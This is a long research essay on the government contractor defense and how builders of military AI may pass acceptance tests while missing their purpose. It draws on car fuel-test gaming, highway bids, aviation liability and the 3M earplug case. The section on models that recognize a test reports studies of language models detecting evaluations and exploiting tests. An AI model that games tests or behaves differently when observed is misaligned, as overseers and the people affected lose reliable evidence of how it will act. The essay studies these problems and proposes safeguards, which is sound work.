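These figures are invented to illustrate the incentive. Testing the detector in dust and fixing what the test reveals would cost the builder $1 million. It would cut the chance of an accident that does $40 million of harm from 5 percent to 1 percent. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size) would fall from $2 million to $0.4 million. The work is worth doing because this $1.6 million reduction is more than the work would cost.

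A builder that must pay for all the harm saves the full $1.6 million, so it does the work. If a defense succeeds 60 percent of the time, the builder pays for only 40 percent of the harm on average. The work then saves it $0.64 million, which is less than the work costs.

| Expected cost | Builder pays for all harm | Defense succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| To the builder, without the dust work | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |
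| To the builder, with the dust work | $1.4 million | $1.16 million |
| Builder's cheaper choice | Do the work | Skip it |
| To injured people, after that choice | None | $1.2 million |

The builder's choice changes once the defense has more than a 37.5 percent chance of success. Full liability would not force the builder to test endlessly, because the builder would still refuse to spend $2 million to prevent $1.6 million of harm.

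Other obstacles to a lawsuit have the same effect as a defense. If there were no defense, but secrecy or distance kept injured people from recovering more than half their losses, the builder would save only $0.8 million by doing the work and would still skip the test. Abolishing the defense might therefore change little for the people who find it hardest to sue.

The example also leaves out the product's military value, which is the best reason for having the defense. If the Osprey's builders had to pay for every dust accident and gained nothing from a stronger engine, they would have had a reason to push the Navy toward barrier filters, even though the filters would reduce engine performance. The defense leaves such choices to officers. But testing the detector in dust doesn't make it less useful in combat, and the argument for the defense is much weaker when the builder is only saving money.

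### Which builders can count on the defense?

A contract that sets only a test score is the closest legal equivalent of a reward function. Such a contract usually leaves the builder without the *Boyle* defense, because nobody in the government has approved a design. *Boyle* therefore gives little protection to a company that maximizes a score and ignores everything else. If the builder expects its defense to succeed only 10 percent of the time, the dust work saves it $1.44 million, so it has good reason to do the work.

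The defense becomes valuable after officials have reviewed a design, so the builder has a reason to shape the record of that review. Arnold & Porter report that litigation often focuses on whether officials had a "back and forth" with the contractor or rubber-stamped its proposals. A builder can respond by inviting close scrutiny, which benefits the buyer. It can also fill the file with meetings and design documents while avoiding any test that might expose a problem. In *Getz*, a thorough review of the whole engine control system was enough, so a cynical builder would pay for a broad review but not for a search for rare failures.

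### A reason to disclose, but not to look

The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Boyle* required builders who use its defense to warn the government of known dangers. Without that duty, Justice Scalia wrote, there would be "some incentive for the manufacturer to withhold knowledge of risks."

In the worked example, suppose the dust test costs $0.3 million of the $1 million and the repair costs the other $0.7 million. The test would reveal the weakness, and a builder that hides the result loses its defense completely.

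| What the builder does | Testing and repair | Expected liability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never runs the test | None | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Tests and warns the army, which uses the detector in dust anyway | $0.3 million | $0.8 million | $1.1 million |
| Tests and repairs the detector | $1.0 million | $0.16 million | $1.16 million |
| Tests and says nothing | $0.3 million | $2.0 million | $2.3 million |

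For a builder that already knows about the danger, silence costs far more than any other choice. Without the duty to warn, silence would cost $1.1 million, the same as a warning, and even a small risk that warning would lose the contract would make silence more attractive. The duty therefore works as Scalia wanted, but never running the test costs the builder least of all. Justice Brennan objected in dissent that the defense can cover a defect "so long as the contractor missed it."

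The majority rejected a stricter rule, partly because it did not want to put a builder that helps with design at risk "unless it identifies all design defects." That is a fair objection to requiring builders to find every defect, but a less convincing reason to excuse a company that skipped an obvious test. Ordinary product liability law takes a position in between.

*Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* (Ausness, 2012) describes how New Jersey's highest court treated risks that manufacturers could not have known about. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), the court refused to let asbestos manufacturers argue that the danger was unknowable when they sold their products. It reasoned in part that this liability would encourage companies to discover risks sooner. Critics replied that the rule imposed an impossible burden and would cause needless bankruptcies. *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*,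 decided two years later, concerned a girl whose teeth became discolored after she took an antibiotic. The court considered what the manufacturer could have known, but required the manufacturer to prove that the information had been unavailable. Most courts now limit the duty to warn to knowable risks.

Under that approach, the detector's builder couldn't use its own ignorance as a defense if a reasonable company would have flown over a dusty road and found the problem. The drawback is that it is often hard to say when a risk became knowable. In the antibiotic case, a 1956 study found that the drug accumulated in the bones and teeth of mice, but researchers did not clearly establish the link to permanent discoloration in people until 1963. A jury had to decide when the company should have made the connection.

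Ausness also doubts that liability can speed up progress that depends on other industries. The detector's builder may be unable to make its software reliable in thick dust until someone invents a better camera, but it can still find out that the software fails in those conditions and tell the army.

### Would builders pass the cost on?

*Boyle*'s majority also argued that a builder exposed to lawsuits would either decline to make the government's design for military equipment or charge more for it, and the government would end up paying the judgments "substantially if not totally." Scalia saw little sense in protecting the government from liability for a design when it builds the equipment itself, but not when it hires a company to do so.

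Brennan thought this was far from obvious. Tort law is supposed to make companies prevent any injury that would cost more than preventing it. If it works, builders will avoid some accidents that would have killed soldiers or government employees, and the government may save money overall.

In the worked example, the majority is right about the price. If the builder passes all its costs on, the army pays an extra $1.4 million for a detector from a fully liable builder and only $0.8 million for one from a builder with the 60 percent defense. But the army's $0.6 million saving comes with $1.2 million of expected harm to people outside the contract. The combined cost is $1.4 million without the defense and $2 million with it.

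Brennan added that if builders could pass on all their liability costs, lawsuits should have "only marginal impact" on their conduct. This undermines both the majority's fear that lawsuits would make builders too cautious and the claim that lawsuits make products safer. The effect of lawsuits probably depends on the contract. Under a fixed price, a builder keeps whatever it later saves by avoiding accidents, and a company that does the dust work can underbid one that doesn't. If the government instead reimburses the builder's actual liability costs, the builder has little financial reason to prevent accidents. Competition also adds little incentive when only one company can build the product.

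The prediction that companies would refuse government work can be tested against evidence. Schooner and Siuda-Pfeffer (2006), in *Post-Katrina Reconstruction Liability*, opposed a 2005 bill to protect disaster-relief contractors, unless someone could show that too few qualified companies were competing for the work or that the insurance market had failed. They warned of *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. In their view, the risk should fall on whoever can best foresee, avoid or insure against it. The bill would have protected contractors that had not followed explicit government direction, and their opposition to it was not a rejection of *Boyle* itself.

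Their test gives no simple answer for the detector, because the builder knows which images it used for training and the army knows where its crews will fly. Someone has to combine these facts, and the builder has less reason to do so if it expects the defense to protect it.

In *Supreme Court and the Products Liability Crisis*, Green and Matasar (1989) looked to *Boyle* for lessons about product liability, while Ronald Cass and Clayton Gillette (1991) treated the defense as a way of allocating public risk by contract. If buyer and builder can divide the risk however they like, an army that wanted a more careful builder could pay it to accept liability. The legal starting point still matters because the bus passengers have no part in that negotiation, and buyer and builder can both save money by leaving the risk with them.

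### The buyer's reasons to specify dust

The defense can change which detector the army prefers to buy, as well as how the builder behaves. If the builder has no defense and passes on its costs, the price includes $1.4 million for a detector with the dust work and $2 million for one without it, so the army saves money by asking for the work. With the 60 percent defense, the figures fall to $1.16 million and $0.8 million, and the army saves money by leaving dust out of the contract. The higher prices that worried Scalia are one of the few ways injuries to outsiders can affect an immune buyer's budget.

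Immunity also weakens the most persuasive reply to critics of the defense, that a warning gives the decision to the party best placed to make it. An officer who learns that the detector fails in dust can keep it away from dusty roads, require a second look before firing, or pay for a repair. The builder can't do the first two and may not know whether they are practical. In the example, the $0.7 million repair prevents $1.6 million of expected harm, so an officer who counted everyone's losses would order it.

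The army's own financial losses may be tiny by comparison. The American military paid $6,000 for each death after the Kunduz hospital attack. At that rate, an accident that killed 20 bus passengers would cost the army $120,000. A 5 percent chance of such an accident has an expected cost of $6,000, which is too little to justify a $0.7 million repair on financial grounds.

Armies have other reasons to avoid killing civilians, including the law of war, public support and the consciences of their officers. They also want equipment that protects their own troops. But testing for a rare condition costs money this year, while the accident may happen years later, under a different officer, or never. Rare conditions are therefore the ones the buyer is most likely to leave out of the specification, and the builder also has the least reason to investigate them.

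### Other pressures on builders

A company that wants another contract has a reason to deliver something useful even if nobody can sue it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe *relational contracts*, which people enforce through social sanctions or by ending a valuable relationship. Such enforcement works best when the buyer notices the failure, can trace it to the builder, and has another supplier available. Britain's Ministry of Defence had few of these advantages with its Chinooks, and it hired Boeing again to convert them.

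Contract remedies and the False Claims Act add little pressure here, because the builder promised nothing about dust and, if it has never tested the detector in dust, can truthfully say it doesn't know how well the detector works there. That answer is still useful to a buyer who asks directly.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Companies can understand what a buyer wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that is rewarded for moving boxes across a room. It ignores a vase in its path because the reward depends only on the boxes. A person paid by the box walks around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because the person reads an unwritten duty into the agreement. It would not be fair to blame the racing boat, which had no concept of a race, but it is fair to blame the detector's builder for ignoring dust, because the builder knows that armies fight in bad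 weather.

But the person in this example also expects that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such sanctions essential to making incomplete contracts work. A specification-compliance defense removes the legal sanction and leaves the others. Understanding a purpose doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay to achieve it. Telling AI systems what to avoid may not be enough either, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicit instructions reduced gaming without eliminating it.

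Unlike the boat, a builder can also negotiate. It can tell the army that the test images contain no dust and offer to add some for a price. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that someone who knows a contract leaves out a circumstance may avoid raising it if doing so would reveal information that makes the contract less valuable. A builder that proposes a dust test suggests to the buyer that dust may be a problem, and a rival that says nothing may look safer. *Boyle*'s duty to warn addresses this only when the builder already knows of an actual danger.

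Courts can punish a company for bad faith, while programmers who find a flaw in a reward can only change the reward or the training. Managers who know that hiding a test result could forfeit the defense, or triple the damages in a fraud case, have a reason to be honest that has no equivalent in training. Engineers can also object or report the company.

Finally, the two kinds of optimizer search differently. Reinforcement learning tries an enormous number of actions and strengthens whatever scores well, which is how it finds loopholes that nobody imagined. A company makes far fewer decisions, usually through people with professional standards, so its failures are more likely to look like neglect than like the boat's endless circles. Each time the builder sets its budget, it may fund more urgent work instead of the dust test. The economic models predict this outcome without assuming bad faith,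 and punishing fraud does little to prevent it because it can happen without anyone lying.

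## What evidence shows that organizations pass the test and miss its purpose?

No published study appears to have measured whether the government contractor defense makes military equipment more or less safe. Most writing on the defense is about legal doctrine. Skubisz-Gonzalez, for example, argues that it protects a growing share of contractors, even from suits by the service members who use their products. This argument is about who can sue, and it doesn't show whether the products have become safer or more dangerous.

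Such a study would be difficult. The Supreme Court announced the *Boyle* test for the whole country, so no states kept older rules and could serve as a comparison. The military keeps many of its accident and test records secret. Skubisz-Gonzalez also points out that the defense can end a case before *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents. A successful defense can therefore keep private the test results a researcher would want to see.

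The remaining evidence is indirect. Economists have measured how carmakers respond to a test, how road builders respond to gaps in a contract, and how accidents change when injured people can no longer sue a manufacturer. The evidence also includes one very large case over a military earplug and some recent research on AI models that recognize when someone is testing them.

### Fuel tests for European cars

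The best measurements come from cars. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compared the fuel that cars burned in an official laboratory test with the fuel they burned on Dutch roads. In the test, a professional driver takes the car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on a treadmill. European governments had used this test to enforce pollution limits and to label cars for buyers for about a decade before they penalized anyone for a poor fuel result.

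That changed in 2007, when the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each carmaker's new vehicles, as measured by the same test. Enforcement began in 2012. No carmaker met the limit when the EU announced it, and companies that left their fleets unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also began to tax cars according to their test results.

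The road figures came from a company that issues fuel cards. Drivers entered their odometer reading each time they filled up, so Reynaert and Sallee could compare the fuel bought with the distance driven. Their final sample covered 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers. They defined the performance gap as the difference between road and laboratory consumption, divided by laboratory consumption. A car that uses 5 liters per 100 kilometers in the laboratory and 6 on the road has a gap of 20 percent.

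The average gap between official and road fuel consumption stayed between 12 and 20 percent for cars released from 1998 to 2006, but was almost 55 percent for cars released in 2014. By then, official consumption had fallen from 6.2 liters per 100 kilometers in 2006 to less than 4, while road consumption had fallen only from 6.5 liters in 2008 to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65 percent of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false. The gap grew substantially at all ten brands they compared.

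Carmakers could do much of this without obviously breaking the law, because the rules did not expressly stop them from modifying the test car. According to media and industry accounts, they removed optional equipment and side mirrors, taped over seams and overinflated the tires. They could also tune an engine for the exact speeds in the test. The carmakers paid the outside laboratories that ran the tests.

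One weakness of the data is that the drivers used company cars and their employers paid for the fuel, so they may drive differently from other people. This could distort the gap in any one year, but it would explain the growth only if these drivers had also changed their habits after 2007. Reynaert and Sallee found that changes in the mix of cars, the distance driven and the date of driving explained little of the trend. Their lowest estimate of the growth, which also allows for the age of the car, is 34 percentage points. A harder problem is that the study wasn't an experiment. The policy applied to every carmaker at once, so there was no comparison group, although the timing makes the policy by far the most likely cause.

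Reynaert and Sallee mainly asked who gains from gaming. A false rating can lead people to buy the wrong car, but gaming also costs a carmaker less than real improvement, and some of the saving reaches buyers as lower prices. In most of their simulations, buyers misled by the rating still gained overall, because the benefit of lower prices outweighed the harm from bad choices, often by about ten to one. Everyone else bore the cost of the missing emission cuts, which they put at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, valuing carbon at $40 a ton. The worked example of the vehicle detector had the same pattern, since the army paid less for a detector without the dust work and the bus passengers bore more of the risk.

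Volkswagen went much further by equipping its diesel cars with a *defeat device*, software that recognized an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The device was illegal, and it concerned nitrogen oxides, not fuel use. In the fuel data, the three largest gaps belonged to Renault, Toyota and Ford, and the pattern ran through the whole industry, so a secret device at one company cannot explain it.

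The decade before 2007 is the most useful part of this history for a military buyer, because the same laboratory test tracked road performance fairly steadily until fines and taxes depended on it. A set of aerial images that measures a detector accurately for researchers could likewise stop doing so once the army uses it to decide whom to pay.

### Gaps in highway contracts

A defense builder works to a contract that its own customer helped write, so road building is a closer comparison than carmaking, where companies face a regulator's test. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) studied highway paving contracts, which governments often have to renegotiate because the work turns out to need changes. Their statistical results suggest that bidders anticipate these changes and adjust their bids strategically.

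In an invented example, a county asks bidders for unit prices on asphalt and digging. It compares the bids using its estimate of 1,000 tons of asphalt and 1,000 cubic yards of digging, but it will pay for the amounts the job actually takes. One bidder has looked at the site and expects 3,000 cubic yards of digging.

| | Asphalt, per ton | Digging, per cubic yard | Total on the county's estimate | Final bill |
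|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bid | $100 | $20 | $120,000 | $160,000 |
| Skewed bid | $80 | $38 | $118,000 | $194,000 |

The skewed bid wins because it looks $2,000 cheaper, but the county ends up paying $34,000 more. The bidder did not lie about its prices. It profits from knowing about the gap and would lose that profit by pointing it out.

Bajari and colleagues also estimate *adaptation costs*, which arise when a contractor has to disrupt its plans and renegotiate after work has started. These came to between 7.5 and 14 percent of the winning bid, or $750,000 to $1.4 million on a $10 million contract. Because bidders expect these costs and include them in their prices, an incomplete specification is expensive for the buyer even when every bidder is honest. This gives the buyer its own reason to write a better one.

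The comparison with the vehicle detector has a serious limit. A road crew that finds more earth than the plans show has to stop and talk to the county, because it can't finish the road otherwise. Software can be delivered without a requirement about dust, and nobody has to notice the omission until the detector is in use. The result may then be an injury rather than a larger bill. The highway study measures money and contains no evidence about safety.

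### Small aircraft after 1994

The studies of cars and roads do not cover liability. Economists have studied what happens when liability ends by looking at small private aircraft. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 exempted their manufacturers from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. If liability makes products safer, one might expect accidents to rise after that age.

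In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok used the 18-year cutoff to estimate how ending manufacturers' liability affected accidents and the behavior of pilots and owners. The end of liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6 percent in the probability of an accident. In a 2013 summary on Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, Tabarrok attributes much of the fall to modest changes in how much and what kind of flying people did. Pilots and owners took fewer risks when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

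This result is evidence against the view that removing liability always makes a product more dangerous. But as Tabarrok explains, the manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so the change in the law could affect only the people flying them. The study is therefore a clean measurement of users' care. It can't show whether a manufacturer that expects protection designs its next plane less carefully, which is the question that matters for *Boyle*.

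The result also depends on users facing harm or loss themselves. Pilots who fly less in bad weather are protecting themselves. The passengers on the bus don't control the detector and can't choose to avoid a road that the software might misread. The army controls the detector, but it was already immune from the passengers' claims before any court considered the builder's defense. Protecting the builder therefore gives the army no new financial reason to be careful.

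Liability can also reduce safety by making new products expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, traced the effects of a surge in liability costs before the 1994 Act. Liability expenses in small aviation rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and by their account this cut sales of new planes by 90 percent. Owners kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also pushed some buyers toward homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

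Their finding supports one of the *Boyle* majority's fears, that builders who face lawsuits will raise prices or refuse the work. If an army put off buying a good detector and its crews went on identifying vehicles by eye, that would be a real harm. It is uncertain how far the finding carries over. The early 1980s also brought a recession and high interest rates, so it is hard to blame liability for the whole collapse in sales. A defense ministry can also absorb a higher price more easily than a private pilot can.

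### The combat earplug

From 1999 to 2015, the American military bought a two-ended earplug from Aearo Technologies, which 3M acquired during that period. One end blocked steady noise, and the other held a filter that softened gunfire but let soldiers hear speech. More than 200,000 people, mostly service members and veterans, eventually brought claims over hearing damage. Judge M. Casey Rodgers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida traced the product's history in *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation* (2020).

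The Army never wrote a specification. Doug Ohlin, who managed its hearing conservation program, chose the two-ended earplug from three concepts at a meeting in 1997. Aearo designed one and sent 25 samples. They were about a quarter inch too long for the Army's standard carrying case, and they stuck out too far under the combat helmet, which Ohlin called "a show stopper." Ohlin also worried about wind noise. Aearo shortened the stem without showing the Army a drawing, and by May 1999 Ohlin had found the new samples acceptable. The first purchase order followed in July.

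The Army's stated objections were about the case, the helmet and the wind. The Army was buying the earplug to protect soldiers' hearing, which required the plug to seal the ear. American and French researchers had earlier tested the filter with good results, but in a single-ended plug. In November 1999, four months after sales began, it "occurred" to Aearo that it had never tested how much noise the version on sale blocked.

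Aearo then ran the tests. An internal report of July 2000, known as the Flange Report after the soft rims on the plug, recorded that the stem was too short for proper insertion, especially in people with medium or large ear canals. The flanges on the outer end could also push against the ear and loosen the plug, often without the wearer noticing. The testers got acceptable results by folding those flanges back before inserting the plug, which was not how Aearo had designed it to be worn. The record showed that Aearo never gave the Army the report, though the two sides disputed much else about the testing and what the company told the government.

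The Army's request to shorten the plug for its carrying case contributed to the problem. According to Bloomberg Government's *3M Officials Say Troops Didn't Need to Know Proper Use of Plugs*, the change meant some users had to roll back the flanges to get a snug fit. An officer could reasonably have accepted that trade-off and trained soldiers to fold the flanges, but without the report, no officer could make that decision.

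The report came out in 2014, when a competitor, Moldex-Metric, sued 3M. Moldex then brought a whistleblower case under the False Claims Act. In 2018, 3M settled claims that it and Aearo had known of the defect and not disclosed it to the military, according to the Department of Justice's *3M Company Agrees to Pay $9.1 Million to Resolve Allegations*. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

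When service members sued for their injuries, 3M raised the government contractor defense. Judge Rodgers rejected it before trial on two grounds. The first was that *Boyle* protects companies doing the government's work under a contract, and Aearo had no contract with the Army when it designed the plug. None of the later purchase orders or contracts covered the design either. A company that makes a product hoping the government will buy it is not carrying out a government decision.

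The second ground was that the Army had not approved reasonably precise specifications. Aearo conceded that it had never shared its nearly thirty pages of drawings and descriptions with the Army. Its lawyers argued that the physical samples the Army received were "far better." Judge Rodgers answered that accepting a product is different from reviewing its design, and that at most Ohlin had "rubber stamped" the second batch. The request for a shorter plug did not count as a specification either, because there were several ways to shorten it and Aearo alone chose one. Judge Rodgers added that the Army perhaps should have looked harder, but that its failure to do so was no reason to protect the company.

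The claims about missing warnings faced an even stricter rule. In the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and its neighbors, a builder has a defense to such claims only if its contract forbade the warning or required specific warnings that conflicted with state law. The Ninth Circuit was more lenient in *Getz*, requiring only that the Army had chosen the manual's warnings.

3M then lost 10 of the first 16 trials, with damages of more than $300 million, according to JURIST's *Federal jury orders 3M to pay $77.5M to veteran* (2022). It appealed, and at a hearing in May 2023 its lawyers said that pretrial rulings had kept a pivotal defense from the jury, according to The American Lawyer's *3M Tells U.S. Appeals Court Gov Contractor Defense Should Overturn Earplug Verdicts* (2023). That August, 3M's *Form 8-K* (2023) announced a settlement of $6.01 billion, payable by 2029,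 with no admission of liability. 3M's *Combat Arms Earplugs Settlement Moves to Final Resolution* (2024) reports that more than 249,000 claimants had registered by March 2024.

Aearo Technologies (2022) gave a different account in a bankruptcy brief, arguing that military and independent laboratories had tested the plug for more than a decade and found it effective, and that no earplug fits every ear. It also said that more than 85 percent of plaintiffs in a sample of several hundred still had normal hearing after they stopped using the plug. These are a defendant's figures, but the settlement does not refute them or establish that the plug injured everyone who registered.

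The injury settlement was about 660 times as large as the fraud settlement. If the defense had succeeded, most of the financial pressure on the company would have disappeared. The case is weaker evidence that the defense causes bad behavior. Aearo made its main choices in 1999 and 2000, with no sign that it was counting on *Boyle*. It even lost its best chance of using the defense by failing to share the drawings.

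### Models that recognize a test

Unlike an earplug, an AI system can change its behavior because it is being tested, so both the company and the product can adapt to the test.

A company can pass the test and miss its purpose without cheating. Suppose it can run the test itself and trains ten versions of the vehicle detector, each of which finds 94.5 percent of vehicles in the long run and so has about a one-in-four chance of passing. If the versions' errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 95 percent. Versions from the same company tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but trying more versions still raises the chance of a pass. The company submits a version that passes, and it works no better in the field than the others. If engineers then adjust the software in response to the same test images, the gap between its score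 and its real performance widens.

Another difficulty is that some language models can detect when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognized tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and often identified their purpose. An older model, Claude 3 Opus, had reasoned unprompted about being tested during an ordinary information-retrieval exercise.

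*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would pick out the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time at the best point in each model, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

That score is moderate, and a difference in internal activity doesn't prove that a model acts on it. The classifier could also be detecting style, since test prompts may read differently from real ones. The experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, which produced the made-up article summary, are better evidence that models exploit tests. None of this research involved a military acceptance test, but the researchers note that awareness of being tested appears to increase with model size, so buyers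 of the most capable systems have the most reason to worry about it.

Someone at Volkswagen had to write the defeat device, but a model might learn in training to tell tests from real use without its builder intending or discovering it. The builder could then certify its test results in good faith, and *Boyle*'s duty to disclose known dangers would not apply.

Buyers accept a product on the assumption that it will behave in service as it did in the test. The vehicle detector is an image classifier and cannot recognize a test, but the assumption can still fail. If every test image came from one camera at one altitude, the software may depend on features that other images lack. For a language model that helps officers choose targets, a buyer also has to ask whether the model recognized that it was being tested and behaved differently as a result.

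### Which evidence comes closest to an AI defense contract?

The table ranks the evidence by how directly it bears on the purchase of military AI.

| Evidence | What it has in common with such a purchase | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The combat earplug | A military buyer with loose requirements, a weakness the builder knew about, and a ruling on the defense | It is a single product with no AI, and nothing shows that the defense influenced the builder. |
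| 2. Language models that recognize tests | The same kind of product | There was no contract, payment or injury. |
| 3. European cars | Companies with a great deal of money depending on a test score | A regulator set the test, and no liability rule changed. |
| 4. Highway contracts | A public buyer with an incomplete specification | The study measures cost, not safety. |
| 5. Small aircraft | A law that removed manufacturers' liability | It measures how people used old planes, not how companies designed new ones. |

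The car study would come first if these findings were ranked by how solid they are, because it rests on millions of observations and shows the same trend at every company. It makes it very likely that builders of military AI will adapt to whatever test decides their payment. The claim that the government contractor defense makes this worse is still only a prediction from economic theory. The aircraft studies come closest to testing it, and they suggest that the answer depends on who can still prevent the accident.

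The evidence also mixes deliberate gaming with honest mistakes. Volkswagen and the carmakers that taped over seams acted deliberately. So does a road builder that spots a bad estimate and prices its bid accordingly, though it may not be breaking any rule. With Britain's Chinook Mk3, the ministry made an honest mistake in assuming that it could do without the software analysis.

The earplug case includes both kinds of failure. When sales started in July 1999, Aearo had apparently not thought to test the finished product. By July 2000 it had a written report of the problem, but it kept selling the plug. Neither the plug nor the Army's approval of it had changed. Only the company's internal records show what it had learned, and they became public 14 years later because a competitor happened to sue.

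## Which changes to contracts or law would make someone answer for omitted conditions?

If the Army had asked Aearo to list its tests before ordering the combat earplug, the company would have had to admit that it had never measured how much noise the finished plug blocked. Some proposals would require such a list from companies selling AI to the military, while others would change who pays after an accident. The vehicle detector, whose contract never mentioned dust, is a test case for all of them. A useful reform would make someone deal with dust before the crew flew or make someone compensate the bus passengers afterward, but few of the proposals do both.

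### Writing down where the system works

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require AI systems to be certified before the military awards a contract. Military builders would have to supply a *model card*, a document describing a model's training and limits, which commercial developers publish voluntarily. The card would list the training data and its known gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, the conditions in which its performance is expected to drop, and the failures found in testing. It would also list uses for which the system "is not certified and should not be fielded."

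The detector's card would show that no training image contained dust, and would rule out using the software in dusty conditions. An officer who sent the detector into a dust storm anyway would at least have decided to use it in those conditions. The group wants this information before the purchase because the training data largely determines how crews can safely use the software later. It gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Germany or Russia.

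The card could leave the bus passengers worse off in court. If the army approved a card showing that the detector had never been exposed to dust, the builder would have a disclosure like Honeywell's sentence about ignition, and the officer's choice would be immune from suit. A binding regulation against uncertified use would remove that immunity for some victims, such as people hurt at an American training range. The bus passengers would still face the exceptions for combat and foreign injuries.

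Certification also takes time, and in his January memo Hegseth treated delay as the greater danger. A ban on uncertified use would plainly constrain operational flexibility, though Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that certification would not. A workable ban therefore needs a waiver for emergencies. A milder rule would require the software to flag images unlike its training data. But the group doubts that operators or current systems can catch such failures consistently in real time, so the army would have to test the flagging feature as carefully as the detector.

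The group's other main proposal is a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon fires, with waivers and an exception for urgent defensive systems. The group cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even minimal awareness of a situation, although one of the studies tested drivers of automated cars. The crew itself decided to fire on the bus, and more time would have helped only if the crew could see what the label was based on.

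### Reporting what nobody has tested

A builder that skips the dust test has no known danger to report under *Boyle*, but it knows that it skipped the test. A contract could require the builder to disclose such gaps. The army would list the conditions it expects to encounter, such as dust, snow, smoke and a different camera, and the builder would enter a score for each one or mark it "untested."

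This would cost very little. A company with a dust score would also look better on the form than one without, which would change the competition for the contract. If every bidder wrote "untested," the army could pay for the test or keep the detector out of dust.

A cautious builder might mark almost every condition untested, and the army would learn nothing from the form. The form also covers only the conditions the army thinks to ask about. The Osprey's builders could have truthfully reported tests in dust without anyone having thought of reactive sand. Like the model card, the form makes an officer responsible for the decision but doesn't give the passengers anyone new to sue.

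### Testing by someone other than the builder

An independent tester can keep its test images secret so that the builder can't adjust the software to suit them. Illinois has adopted a version of outside checking for civilian AI. In July 2026 it became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

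The law's audits check whether companies have followed their own published standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A detector company with no standard for dust would therefore pass. A military buyer should avoid this weakness, so an outside tester needs the power to choose the test conditions as well as judge the results.

Good testing of this kind is expensive. Testing ten conditions with more than 300 vehicles each would take over 3,000 vehicles, and someone would have to verify the label on every one. Combinations such as dust at dusk would take more. Secret images also lose their value if the builder can keep submitting new versions until one passes, so the tester would have to limit attempts or use fresh images each time.

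Independent testing helps the passengers more than a form does. It produces a dated result from someone with no stake in the sale. Unless the government classified that result, the passengers could use it against a builder that received it and did nothing.

### Checking again after an update

The government accepts the detector once, but the builder can retrain it every month. The contract could require the old version to stay in service until the new one passes the same outside test, including in conditions the update was not meant to affect. A builder that installed an unapproved version would then breach the contract and could hardly claim that the government had chosen that version.

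Retesting can delay an urgent repair, and even without retesting, the Patriot correction reached Dhahran a day late. The contract could allow emergency updates before retesting if the builder reported them at once and the army tested them within days.

Monitoring would address a different problem, the builder's ignorance of omitted conditions. If crews recorded each label that later proved wrong and sent the records to the builder, the builder would soon learn that dust causes errors, and *Boyle*'s duty to warn would apply. But the army might not send anyone back to a battlefield to check what was on the road. Exercises would give better data because the army knows the identity of every vehicle in them.

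### Paying for results

A buyer could also pay for what the product achieves instead of trying to describe the product. The Federation of American Scientists' *Outcome-Based Contracting Reorients Government IT Acquisition Around Public Value and Mission Results* recommends this for government software. The agency would set a goal, such as cutting the time to resolve a caller's problem by 30 percent. The company would deliver in small steps, and the agency would continue or expand the contract only if the results improved.

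The paper's main case is the Social Security Administration's telephone system. The agency hired Verizon in 2020 under a long, detailed specification, parts of which required outdated technology. The system had six separate queues, so an agent in one could not take calls waiting in another. It opened in December 2023, and the agency moved its national phone line to a different system about ten months later, after spending over $160 million. It still paid Verizon the rest of the $125 million contract. For the replacement, the agency first tried Amazon's commercial system at one call center in Pennsylvania.

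Outcome measures can fail in the same way as test scores. The agency counted callbacks in ways that lowered the reported waiting time without necessarily getting people help sooner. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges this problem and recommends choosing measures carefully. It also notes that yearly budgets and a shortage of skilled staff make these contracts hard to run, and that traditional contracts still suit stable, well-understood products.

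Rare accidents are a harder problem than phone calls. Suppose the army offered a bonus if the detector caused no serious accident. In the earlier worked example, the dust work cost a builder with a 60 percent defense $0.36 million more than it saved. To make up that difference, the bonus would have to be more than $9 million, because the work raises the chance of earning it by only four percentage points. The army would pay the bonus 99 times out of 100 to obtain $1 million of work, so it would do much better to order the dust test directly.

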